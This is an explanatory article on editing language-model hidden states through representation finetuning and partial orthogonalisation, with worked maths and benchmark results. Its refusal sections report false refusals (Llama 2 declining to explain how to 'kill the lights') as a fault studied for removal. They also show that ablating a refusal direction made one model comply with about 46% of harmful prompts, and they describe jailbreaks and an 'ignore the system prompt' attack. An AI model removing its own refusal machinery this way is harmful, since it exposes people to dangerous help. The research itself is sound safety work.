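# Representation finetuning and partial orthogonalisation: editing the hidden states of language models

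## What are hidden states, and how can they be edited?

Representation finetuning and partial orthogonalisation are two methods for changing how a language model behaves without retraining the whole model. Both edit the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text while predicting the next word. In representation finetuning, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, a developer trains a small function that rewrites some of these numbers while the model runs. In partial orthogonalisation, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, a developer takes the trace that an unwanted behaviour leaves in the hidden states, subtracts part of what it shares with a behaviour worth keeping, and removes the rest from the hidden states. Both methods are supposed to change the target behaviour and little else. Much of the evidence on whether they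 do comes from attempts to make chat models refuse fewer harmless requests.

### From tokens to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most large models are transformers, which the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) divides into three parts. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers that also reflects the token's place in the text. A stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, then computes a new vector for every token from the vectors one layer below. After the last layer, an output step converts a token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

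Each layer has two main components. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a sentence begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At this point "it" could refer to the chicken or the road, so its vector may carry information about both. The same word would get a different vector in another sentence.

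A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Researchers also call it an activation or a representation. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 640 hidden states. Each has length d, which was 512 in the original transformer and can reach the tens of thousands in large models.

What makes hidden states convenient to edit is that a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it:

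new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feedforward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, most of which can be absorbed into neighbouring weights.) Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and so does a researcher's edit. An edit after layer 10 feeds into every layer above it and, through attention, can reach the hidden states of later tokens that the researcher did not edit.

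### Directions, dot products and projections

The individual numbers in a hidden state usually mean nothing by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and the matrices that read from and write to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions instead of single coordinates. A direction is a unit vector, an arrow of length 1 in the d-dimensional space of hidden states.

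The dot product measures how much of a direction a hidden state contains. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. For example, if a hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the direction is ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), where the hat marks a length of 1, their dot product, written ŵᵀh, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A dot product of zero means that the two vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), and a negative one means that h points partly in the direction opposite to ŵ.

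Multiplying the direction ŵ by this number gives the projection of h onto ŵ, which is the part of h that lies along ŵ. Here it is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the projection from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to ŵ.

A subspace extends the idea from one direction to several. Two directions in three-dimensional space span a plane, and one can project a vector onto that plane just as onto a line. In a real model, a subspace might have 4 dimensions out of 4,096. LoReFT, the main form of representation finetuning, edits hidden states only within a small subspace like this.

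### The linear representation hypothesis

This geometry is useful only if directions correspond to something. The best-known illustration that they do comes from work on word vectors in 2013. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", so the difference between "woman" and "man" seems to act as a gender direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalised such observations into the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each feature of the input has its own direction, and the network represents several features at once by adding their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The paper also argues that a network could store far more features than it has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of almost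 orthogonal directions. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

The linear representation hypothesis remains unproven, and its strong form, that every feature is a direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week on a circle, for instance, and some represent numbers along a spiral. The weak form holds only that some features are directions. There is evidence that film-review sentiment, the gender of nouns and the latitude of places are, but the weak form is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of those features.

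Results also depend heavily on the choice of feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a feature off the hidden states) identified whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probe instead identified whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues conclude that claims about such results need to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. They also point out that a probe can show that a feature is readable from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it to produce its output. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires changing the hidden states and observing how the output changes.

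### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference in means. A researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as positive and negative film reviews, runs the model on both, and records the hidden states at a fixed layer and token position. The researcher then subtracts the negative set's average hidden state from the positive set's and divides the resulting vector by its length to get the direction.

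Suppose the averages are (4, 5) for positive reviews and (1, 1) for negative ones. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the same ŵ as above.

Averaging works because details specific to single reviews, such as the film or the reviewer's vocabulary, tend to cancel out, while consistent differences between the two sets remain. The weakness is that unintended differences remain too, so if the positive reviews happened to be longer, the direction would contain some "length" along with the sentiment. The method needs few examples, and Wang and colleagues used 128 prompts in each set. It produces a different candidate direction at each layer and position, and researchers usually pick one by testing the candidates on held-out prompts.

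### Two basic edits

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states while it runs. The two elementary edits are addition and ablation.

Addition replaces h with h + αw, where w is the steering vector and α sets the strength. With w = ŵ and α = 3, the hidden state (2, 1) becomes (2, 1) + (1.8, 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4). Its dot product with ŵ rises from 2 to 5, and the part orthogonal to ŵ does not change. In the film example, the model should now write as though the text were more positive. A negative α moves the hidden state in the opposite direction.

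Ablation subtracts from h its projection onto ŵ, which gives h − ŵŵᵀh. Here (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), and the dot product with ŵ falls to 0. Later layers therefore receive no component along ŵ from this hidden state.

Addition moves every hidden state by the same vector, here (1.8, 2.4), so the differences between states are preserved. Ablation erases all differences along ŵ, but leaves a state such as (4, −3) unchanged because it is already orthogonal to ŵ. Ablation does not necessarily produce a neutral state. In the invented numbers above, the average negative review has a dot product of 1.4 with ŵ and the average positive review has one of 6.4. Ablation sets the dot product to 0, which is below the negative average rather than halfway between the two.

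Wang and colleagues add a vector at a single layer but ablate at all layers and all token positions. This is probably because an added vector persists in the residual stream's running sum, while a component removed at layer 10 can return at layer 11, when the next attention or feedforward output writes it back.

How well these edits work depends on how closely the hypothesis holds for the behaviour being edited. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can change between layers or languages, and that directions for different features are rarely exactly orthogonal. If two directions are not orthogonal, an edit along one also moves the hidden state along the other.

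### Changing the weights instead

The usual way to alter a model's behaviour is to change its weights, the numbers in the matrices that each layer applies to the hidden states. In full finetuning, a developer trains the model further on new examples, which may adjust every weight and produces a new set of weights as large as the old one. This also changes the hidden states, but nobody specifies which of them should change or in what direction, and the changes may occur at any layer and any token. An edit to hidden states leaves the original weights frozen, and a developer can switch it off to get the unmodified model back.

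LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also changes weights but restricts the form of the change. It freezes a chosen weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B and A of rank 8, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. After training, a developer can merge BA into W, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. The merged matrix acts on every token that passes through it. Representation finetuning also makes a low-rank change, but applies it to the hidden states at chosen layers and positions, such as the first few and last few tokens of a prompt. Its function runs as an extra step, which adds a small amount of computation that does not grow with the length of the prompt.

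### Refusals, jailbreaks and the tests for them

Developers train chat models to decline dangerous requests. Declining to answer "how do I kill someone?" is a true refusal. Wang and colleagues contrast this with "how do I kill a Python process?", which a programmer might ask when trying to stop a running program. Declining this question is a false refusal, also called overrefusal, because the request is harmless and only resembles a harmful one. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat, an older chat model from Meta, refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom, on the grounds that it should not encourage violence.

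A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a model can refuse a harmful request that is stated plainly but comply when the same request is disguised.

Earlier work traced much of a chat model's refusal behaviour to a single direction in its hidden states. That made refusal an obvious place to try selective edits that reduce false refusals but keep the true ones. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, and Wang and colleagues use several kinds of test to check such edits.

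| Kind of test | Benchmarks | Desired result after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | PHTest, OR-Bench, XSTest, OKTest | The model answers more of them |
| Harmful prompts, put plainly | JailbreakBench | The model still refuses |
| Harmful prompts with a jailbreak in front | JailbreakBench requests with prefixes from JailbreakHub | The model refuses as often as before |
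| General knowledge | MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | No loss of accuracy |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K (word problems) | No loss of accuracy |
| Fluency | Perplexity on ordinary text | No rise |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave each token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a sharp rise after an edit is a sign that the edit damaged the model's command of language.

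Scoring refusals takes more judgement. A simple method is to search each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count everything else as compliance, including rambling or useless answers to harmful requests. Both groups therefore also grade the responses with a second model trained to recognise harmful content. Wang and colleagues use WildGuard, and Goyal and Daumé use Llama Guard 2.

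## How does representation finetuning change hidden states?

Representation finetuning grew out of an experiment that tests what a hidden state encodes. A researcher replaces part of the hidden state from one prompt with the matching part from another prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. LoReFT makes the same kind of replacement, but a small trained function computes the new part.

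### The experiment behind the method

An interchange intervention tests what a hidden state encodes by replacing it with the hidden state from another prompt. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know whether the hidden state at "France" after layer 10 encodes the country. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", records the hidden state at "Italy" after the same layer, and reruns the first prompt with that hidden state in place of the one at "France". If the model now outputs "Rome", the hidden state at that point carried the information that determined the answer.

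Replacing the whole hidden state transfers everything that differs between the two, so the test cannot show where in the vector the country sits. A distributed interchange intervention replaces only the part that lies in a chosen subspace:

new hidden state = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here b is the hidden state from the base prompt (France) and s is the one from the source prompt (Italy). R is a matrix with r rows and d columns, where d is the number of entries in a hidden state and r is much smaller. Each row of R is a direction, and the rows are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Multiplying R by b gives r dot products, one per row, which are the coordinates of b within the subspace. Rs gives the coordinates of s, so Rs − Rb is the change needed in each coordinate. Rᵀ, which is R with its rows and columns exchanged, converts those r numbers into a vector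 with d entries by multiplying each row of R by its number and adding up the results.

The researcher still has to find R. Earlier work searched by brute force through alignments that researchers had picked by hand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) replaced this with distributed alignment search, which finds R by gradient descent. Training adjusts only R, not the model's weights, to make the expected answer ("Rome") as probable as possible after the swap. Researchers then test R on new pairs of prompts and measure how often the swap produces the expected answer, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls interchange intervention accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, and used training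 to find the size of the subspace too, which researchers had previously found by trial and error.

A successful search shows that changing a few coordinates of a hidden state can predictably redirect the model's output. *ReFT* drops the source prompt, because a developer who already knows what output they want can use training to look for coordinates that produce it.

### LoReFT

LoReFT stands for low-rank linear subspace representation finetuning. Its formula is the one above with Rs replaced by a learned expression, Wh + b:

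new hidden state = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The hidden state is now written h, and b now denotes a bias, which is a list of r learned constants. W is a second learned matrix of the same shape as R, but its rows need not be orthonormal. Rh gives the current coordinates of h in the subspace, and Wh + b gives the coordinates it should have instead, so the change to make in those coordinates is Wh + b − Rh.

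For example, suppose each hidden state has three numbers and the subspace has one dimension, with h = (2, 1, 3), R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 1, 0) and b = 0.5.

1. The current coordinate is Rh = 2.
2. The target coordinate is Wh + b = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
3. The change is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.
4. Rᵀ turns this into the vector (−0.5, 0, 0).
5. Adding the vector to h gives (1.5, 1, 3).

In this example, W makes the target depend on the second number of the hidden state, and R makes the edit change the first. If the second number had been 4, the target would have been 4.5 and the result (4.5, 4, 3). The edit therefore depends on the hidden state, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount to every hidden state.

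The second and third numbers did not change because the edit only changes the hidden state within the subspace spanned by the rows of R. Multiplying the bracket by Rᵀ always gives a linear combination of those rows. If a direction v is orthogonal to all of them, its dot product with the added vector is zero, so its dot product with the hidden state is the same before and after the edit. Within the subspace, the edit replaces the old coordinates Rh with Wh + b. Because the rows are orthonormal, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so multiplying the new hidden state by R gives Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b.

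Both elementary edits from the previous section are special cases of the LoReFT formula. With W = 0 and b = 0, the formula becomes h − RᵀRh, which ablates the subspace. With W = R, the two matrix terms cancel and leave h + Rᵀb, which adds a fixed steering vector. LoReFT can learn either edit or something in between.

Representation finetuning restricts the direction of an edit but not its size, so training can move a hidden state a long way within the subspace. Directions outside the subspace are guaranteed to stay unchanged only at the edited layer. The next layer computes its attention and feedforward outputs from the edited hidden state, and those outputs can point in any direction. *ReFT* suggests that the method may work largely through these later computations, by creating new causal pathways or by strengthening and weakening existing ones.

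### Training, layers and tokens

To train a LoReFT edit, a developer needs examples of prompts with the desired responses. The loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the response:

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | prompt, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the desired response, and p is the probability the edited model assigns to it, given the prompt and the correct earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. Gradient descent adjusts R, W and b to reduce this loss, using gradients passed back through the frozen layers. For classification tasks, the developer also trains a small classifier on top of the last layer. The loss does not penalise changes to the model's other behaviour, so any selectivity has to come from the restricted form of the edit and from the training examples.

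LoReFT trains few values. With rank 8 and hidden states of length 4,096, R and W each hold 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers and b holds 8, for a total of 65,544 per intervention. LoRA trains almost exactly as many at the same rank for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, so LoReFT's saving comes from how the two methods are normally used. One LoReFT intervention in each of LLaMA 7B's 32 layers adds up to about 2.1 million numbers, which matches the 0.031% of the model's size that *ReFT* lists for its reasoning experiments. The LoRA setup in the same comparison trained 0.826%.

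A developer must also choose which layers and prompt tokens to edit. For instruction following, *ReFT* searched over settings on LLaMA 7B and selected rank 4 edits to the first five and last five tokens at layers 3, 9, 18 and 24. Using the same function at all positions in a layer reduces the number of parameters and sometimes improves results. Editing several tokens always worked better than editing one, but editing too many slowed training. A higher rank did not reliably help.

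Representation finetuning edits hidden states only in the prompt, but the edits affect the whole response. A transformer stores intermediate results for each prompt token in a key-value cache, which attention uses each time the model generates a new token. Editing the prompt's hidden states changes these stored results, so the model needs no further edits during generation.

In the first of two small experiments on how much such an edit can do, the researchers simplified LoReFT to a rank-one edit without the Wh term, which has 4,097 parameters in LLaMA 7B. They applied it to the last prompt token at one layer and trained it to make the model reproduce the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. At most layers, the edited model reproduced 2,048 tokens without a mistake. When the edit was trained on random tokens instead, the model reproduced at most 128. The book was probably in the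 model's training data, so the edit seems to have mostly triggered text already stored in the weights.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 Chat on five replies from GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses almost every request. They edited only the last prompt token at layer 15, with 32,772 parameters, and training took under 30 seconds. When they asked the edited model which of two kinds of dog people find cuter, it warned against swaying opinions and gave no answer. The researchers gave sample replies but did not measure a refusal rate, and the unedited model also avoided the question about dogs. Together, the two experiments show that a small edit can have a large effect, since changing one token at one layer can determine thousands of tokens of output.

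A third demonstration concerns whether separate behaviours can have separate directions. The researchers divided a rank-eight subspace in LLaMA 7B into two halves, trained one half to complete English sentences in German and the other to follow instructions, and then switched on both. When they asked in English how to reduce air pollution, the model listed suggestions in German, although it had not been trained on that combination. The evidence again consists of examples. It suggests that a developer can train two edits in orthogonal subspaces and combine them, but not that each edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

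### DiReFT, and which parts of the formula matter

DiReFT is a simpler version that trains faster:

new hidden state = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

DiReFT removes LoReFT's orthonormality requirement and does not subtract the current coordinates, so it adds to the old values instead of overwriting them. With W₂ = (1, 0, 0) and the other numbers from the example above, DiReFT computes 1.5 and adds it to the first number, which gives (3.5, 1, 3). The formula closely resembles LoRA's, and *ReFT* describes DiReFT as LoRA applied directly to hidden states at chosen positions.

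On arithmetic word problems, LLaMA 7B averaged 31.3% accuracy when the edit added a fixed vector, h + Rᵀb, and 37.1% when it set the coordinates to fixed values, h + Rᵀ(b − Rh). Full LoReFT reached 42.6%, about the same as a variant without the subtraction (42.9%) and one without orthonormal rows (42.4%). DiReFT, which lacks both, scored 40.6%. The 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

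Letting the edit depend on the hidden state, through the term Wh, helped most. This term also doubles the number of parameters, so part of the gain may come from the extra parameters. The orthonormal rows and the subtraction make LoReFT easy to describe geometrically, but they added little accuracy on this task.

### The 2024 results

*ReFT* compared LoReFT with full finetuning, LoRA and several other methods that train few parameters. The models ranged from RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, to LLaMA 13B. All of them are old by current standards, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

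| Task and measure | Model | LoReFT | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning, average accuracy on 8 datasets (%) | LLaMA 7B | 80.2 | 74.7 | – |
| | LLaMA 13B | 83.3 | 80.5 | – |
| | Llama 2 7B | 81.8 | 77.6 | – |
| | Llama 3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | – |
| Arithmetic reasoning, average accuracy on 4 datasets (%) | LLaMA 7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | – |
| | LLaMA 13B | 49.6 | 51.1 | – |
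| Instruction following, win rate against an older OpenAI model (%) | Llama 2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| Language understanding, average score on GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 | 88.6 |

LoReFT did best on commonsense reasoning, where the model picks an answer to a multiple-choice question without explaining it. It also beat DoRA, a stronger variant of LoRA, by 2.1 points on LLaMA 7B and 1.4 on Llama 3 8B. In the instruction-following test, GPT-4 judged whether the tuned model's answers were better than text-davinci-003's. A version of LoReFT trained on 1,000 examples, 1/64 of the data, won 81.9% of the comparisons.

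On arithmetic, LoReFT scored lower than LoRA with both models. The gap was widest on GSM8K, where LLaMA 7B solved 26.0% of problems with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA. These tasks require the model to write out its reasoning before answering. *ReFT* suggests that the effect of editing the prompt's hidden states fades as the response gets longer, and that the problems are also harder. On GLUE, a collection of text classification tasks, LoReFT scored half a point lower than LoRA with the smaller RoBERTa model and matched it with the larger one.

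The LoRA scores come from earlier papers, and the researchers originally trained LoReFT for more passes through the data. When they repeated the LLaMA runs with matched training, LoReFT kept most of its lead on commonsense reasoning (79.5% on LLaMA 7B) but fell further behind on arithmetic (39.3%). However, they chose LoReFT's settings on separate development data, and they say that much of the competing work tuned on the test sets, which would inflate that work's scores.

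These experiments all measure how well a model learns the task it is trained on, not whether it keeps its other abilities better than it would if its weights were trained instead.

### ReFT-r1: a single trained direction

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReFT-r1, a rank-one method that can detect a concept in a text, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and steer a model towards it. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction w of length 1 at one layer, from 72 responses that contain the concept and 72 that do not.

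During training, the method processes a text in four steps.

1. It takes the dot product of w with the hidden state of every token and sets negative results to zero. The result for token i is its activation, aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w), which measures how strongly the concept is present there.
2. It picks the k largest activations in the text and averages them. Call this average m.
3. It adds m × w to the hidden state of every token, including those with an activation of zero.
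4. It computes a loss with two parts. The first is the same language-modelling loss as in LoReFT. The second is a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of all activations outside the top k, where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a text has five tokens whose dot products with w are 4, −1, 0.5, 2 and 0, and let k = 2. Negative dot products become 0, so the activations are 4, 0, 0.5, 2 and 0. The two largest average 3, so training adds 3w to all five hidden states. The only other nonzero activation is 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5λ.

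The language-modelling part of the loss favours a direction that makes the desired responses more probable when the hidden state is moved along it, while the penalty favours a direction that is active on only a few tokens, which makes it more useful for detecting the concept.

ReFT-r1 uses the top-k average only during training. For steering, the edit is h + αw, where the user chooses the strength α. This is the addition edit from the previous section, but the direction w comes from gradient descent on the model's output instead of from a difference in means.

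Despite their similar names, ReFT-r1 and LoReFT are used quite differently. LoReFT computes a new edit for each hidden state, overwrites the old coordinates in a subspace that usually has several dimensions, and acts on a few prompt tokens, often at several layers. ReFT-r1 adds one fixed vector at one layer to every token, both in the prompt and in the response as the model writes it. The vector has only d parameters, where d is the length of a hidden state (4,096, for example). Goyal and Daumé use ReFT-r1 in their tests of refusal, so their results are for a trained steering vector and may not apply to LoReFT.

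### How ReFT-r1 compares with prompting and finetuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark also called AxBench, which covers 500 concepts and two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. To test steering, the researchers give a model ordinary instructions and try to make it bring in an unrelated concept. A second language model gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, addresses the instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent response that contains the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

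The detection test measures how well a method separates texts that contain the concept from texts that do not. The metric, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Steering, 0–2 | Detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full finetuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – |
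| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was the most effective way to make a model mention a concept. A language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction. LoReFT came second. ReFT-r1 did far better than the other single-direction methods, including directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find features in hidden states without labelled examples. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 came close to prompting, with 0.633 against 0.698 at layer 10. On the 9B model at layer 20, ReFT-r1 scored about the same as it had on the smaller model (0.630), but prompting scored much higher (1.075).

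Difference in means, linear probes and ReFT-r1 showed no statistically significant difference in how well they detected concepts, but their steering scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.543. A direction that is good for detecting a concept may therefore not be good for making the model produce it. Training against the model's output, as ReFT-r1 does, closed part of the gap between detection and steering.

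As Wu, Arora and colleagues increased the steering strength α, responses followed the instructions less well with every method. ReFT-r1 also had this problem, but it produced the highest concept score of the steering methods at any given level of instruction following.

### Training on preferences

The language-modelling loss rewards the desired response without comparing it with what the model would otherwise have written. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, proposed a loss that does compare them, called reference-free preference steering (RePS). Each training example contains an instruction, an ordinary response and a response that includes the concept. Training then uses the same direction in two ways:

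- With the steering vector added, the concept response should become more probable than the ordinary one.
- With the hidden state's positive component along the vector removed, the ordinary response should become more probable than the concept response.

For the first case, the loss computes a margin:

Δ⁺ = β⁺ × (mean log probability per token of the concept response) − (mean log probability per token of the ordinary response)

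The weight β⁺ is at least 1 and grows when the unmodified model assigns the concept response a low probability, so training puts more weight on unlikely responses. The second case has a matching margin, Δ⁻, with the two responses exchanged. The total loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as either margin grows.

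RePS is "reference-free", meaning that its loss has no term to keep the steered model close to the original. An earlier method, BiPO, included such a term. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this works against steering, which is meant to produce text the original model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, BiPO scored only 0.217, against 0.892 for RePS. Dropping the term improved steering, but keeping it might have limited side effects.

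The gain over a plain language-modelling loss was smaller. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that varying the strength α at random while training the vector greatly improved ordinary training. On the same 9B test, this raised the score of a simple steering vector from 0.024 in AxBench to 0.788, well above ReFT-r1's 0.630. RePS scored another 0.1 higher. On the larger Gemma 3 27B, RePS scored 1.269, the language-modelling loss 1.228 and prompting 1.547.

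LoReFT did badly on the larger models. With RePS, it scored 0.757 on the 9B model but 0.651 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.436 on Gemma 3 27B, where the single steering vector scored almost three times as high. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a wider search for settings might have helped. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that LoReFT's advantage in the 2024 experiments carries over to larger models and other tasks.

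RePS vectors can also suppress a concept when applied with a negative strength. This usually worked less well than a system prompt telling the model to avoid the concept, but it worked better when the user's message told the model to ignore the system prompt. Against this attack on Gemma 3 27B, the vector scored 0.734 out of 2 and the system prompt 0.275. Larger models follow instructions more readily, including instructions to ignore earlier ones, but a message cannot switch off an edit to the hidden states. The test measures whether an attacker can undo the steering, not whether steering makes the model easier to attack in other ways.

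### Editing only a few prompt tokens

ReFT-r1 and RePS vectors act on every token, including each new response token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied *ReFT*'s choice of positions to steering vectors. Its prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV) method still adds a fixed vector, h + αv, but only at a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt.

Bao and colleagues also train α together with v, whereas in the earlier methods the user has to test many values of α for each concept and pick the best. Training both is harder to keep stable because the edit depends on the product of α and v, so a large step in either can make it too strong. They derived a rule for how the starting values and step sizes should grow with the width of the model. Under this rule, if either α or v learns faster, the other should learn proportionally more slowly. A developer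 still has to tune these settings, but only once per model and layer instead of once per concept.

In tests on three models, the best choice was the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Editing the whole prompt put more of the concept into the response but lowered the overall score, because the responses became worse in other respects. On the full benchmark, with a preference-based loss, PrOSV scored higher than earlier steering vectors:

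| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| LoReFT (original AxBench result) | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| Steering vector with RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| PrOSV | 0.803 | 0.905 |

On a third model, Qwen2.5 32B, PrOSV scored 1.102 and prompting scored 1.060, though this test covered only 100 concepts. So steering vectors had overtaken prompting on two of the three models.

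Bao and colleagues also measured what steering towards a concept did to unrelated abilities, using shortened versions of MMLU and GSM8K. Without steering, Qwen2.5 32B solved 97.0% of the arithmetic problems. A vector applied to every token reduced this to 6.6%, PrOSV to 78.2%, and a prompt asking for the same concept to 93.4%. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 41.1%, 58.4% and 63.8% respectively. (These figures are for vectors trained with the language-modelling loss. The preference-based loss made the damage from full-sequence vectors worse in most cases and made little difference to PrOSV.)

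Where a vector is applied therefore matters a great deal for its side effects, at least in arithmetic, where the model has to write a long chain of correct steps and a full-sequence vector acts on every one. But on the arithmetic prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, PrOSV steered less successfully than the full-sequence vector on both Gemma models, scoring 0.49 against 0.64 on the 9B model. Weaker steering may explain part of the accuracy it preserved there. On Qwen2.5 32B, PrOSV had both a better steering score (1.04 against 0.75) and a smaller loss of accuracy.

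## How does partial orthogonalisation change hidden states?

Partial orthogonalisation needs no training, unlike representation finetuning, which learns its edit by gradient descent. A developer averages hidden states over three sets of prompts, calculates a direction from the averages, and removes it from the model's hidden states. Wang and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, designed it to reduce false refusals. They had to account for the overlap between the directions for false and true refusals, because removing the false-refusal direction also made a model comply with harmful requests.

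### Two refusal vectors

The three sets of prompts are harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful (often called pseudo-harmful), and ordinary harmless requests. The developer runs the model on all of them and computes two differences in means:

- false-refusal vector w = average on pseudo-harmful prompts − average on ordinary harmless prompts
- true-refusal vector v = average on harmful prompts − average on ordinary harmless prompts

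The developer then divides each vector by its length. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the averages are (1, 1) for ordinary prompts, (6, 1) for harmful ones and (5, 4) for pseudo-harmful ones. The true-refusal difference is (5, 0), which gives v = (1, 0). The false-refusal difference is (4, 3), which gives w = (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.8, so the two vectors are only about 37° apart.

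Wang and colleagues ablated w in Llama 2 7B Chat to reduce false refusals, but this also raised the model's compliance with harmful prompts from 2.3% to 46.1% (from 3 to 59 of 128 prompts). The vector w therefore contained much of what the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

Some overlap between w and v is unsurprising. A question about killing a Python process shares vocabulary with a question about killing a person, and if the model refuses both, its hidden states probably share whatever leads to the refusal. Subtracting the same average to get both vectors also adds some overlap. If the ordinary prompts were longer than those in the other two sets, w and v would both contain a "shorter prompt" component. In a space with thousands of dimensions, three averages that differ from one another by similar amounts and in unrelated ways form roughly an equilateral triangle. The two vectors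 would then be about 60° apart, with a dot product of about 0.5, even if neither had anything to do with refusal.

A large dot product is therefore weak evidence that true and false refusals share a mechanism. The jump in harmful compliance is much stronger evidence, because it comes from changing the hidden states and observing what the model does.

### Subtracting the shared part

Partial orthogonalisation subtracts some of w's component along v before ablating it:

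w′ = w − λvvᵀw

Here vvᵀw is the projection of w onto v, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of it to subtract. The calculation below uses λ = 0.6 and the vectors above.

1. The dot product vᵀw is 0.8, so the projection of w onto v is (0.8, 0).
2. Multiplying the projection by λ gives (0.48, 0).
3. Subtracting this from w gives w′ = (0.32, 0.6).
4. The length of w′ is 0.68, and dividing by it gives the unit vector (0.47, 0.88).
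5. The model runs with this direction ablated, so each hidden state h becomes h − w′w′ᵀh.

The division in step 4 is needed because the ablation formula requires a vector of length 1. With the vector from step 3, which has length 0.68, the formula would remove only 0.68², or 46%, of each hidden state's component along that direction.

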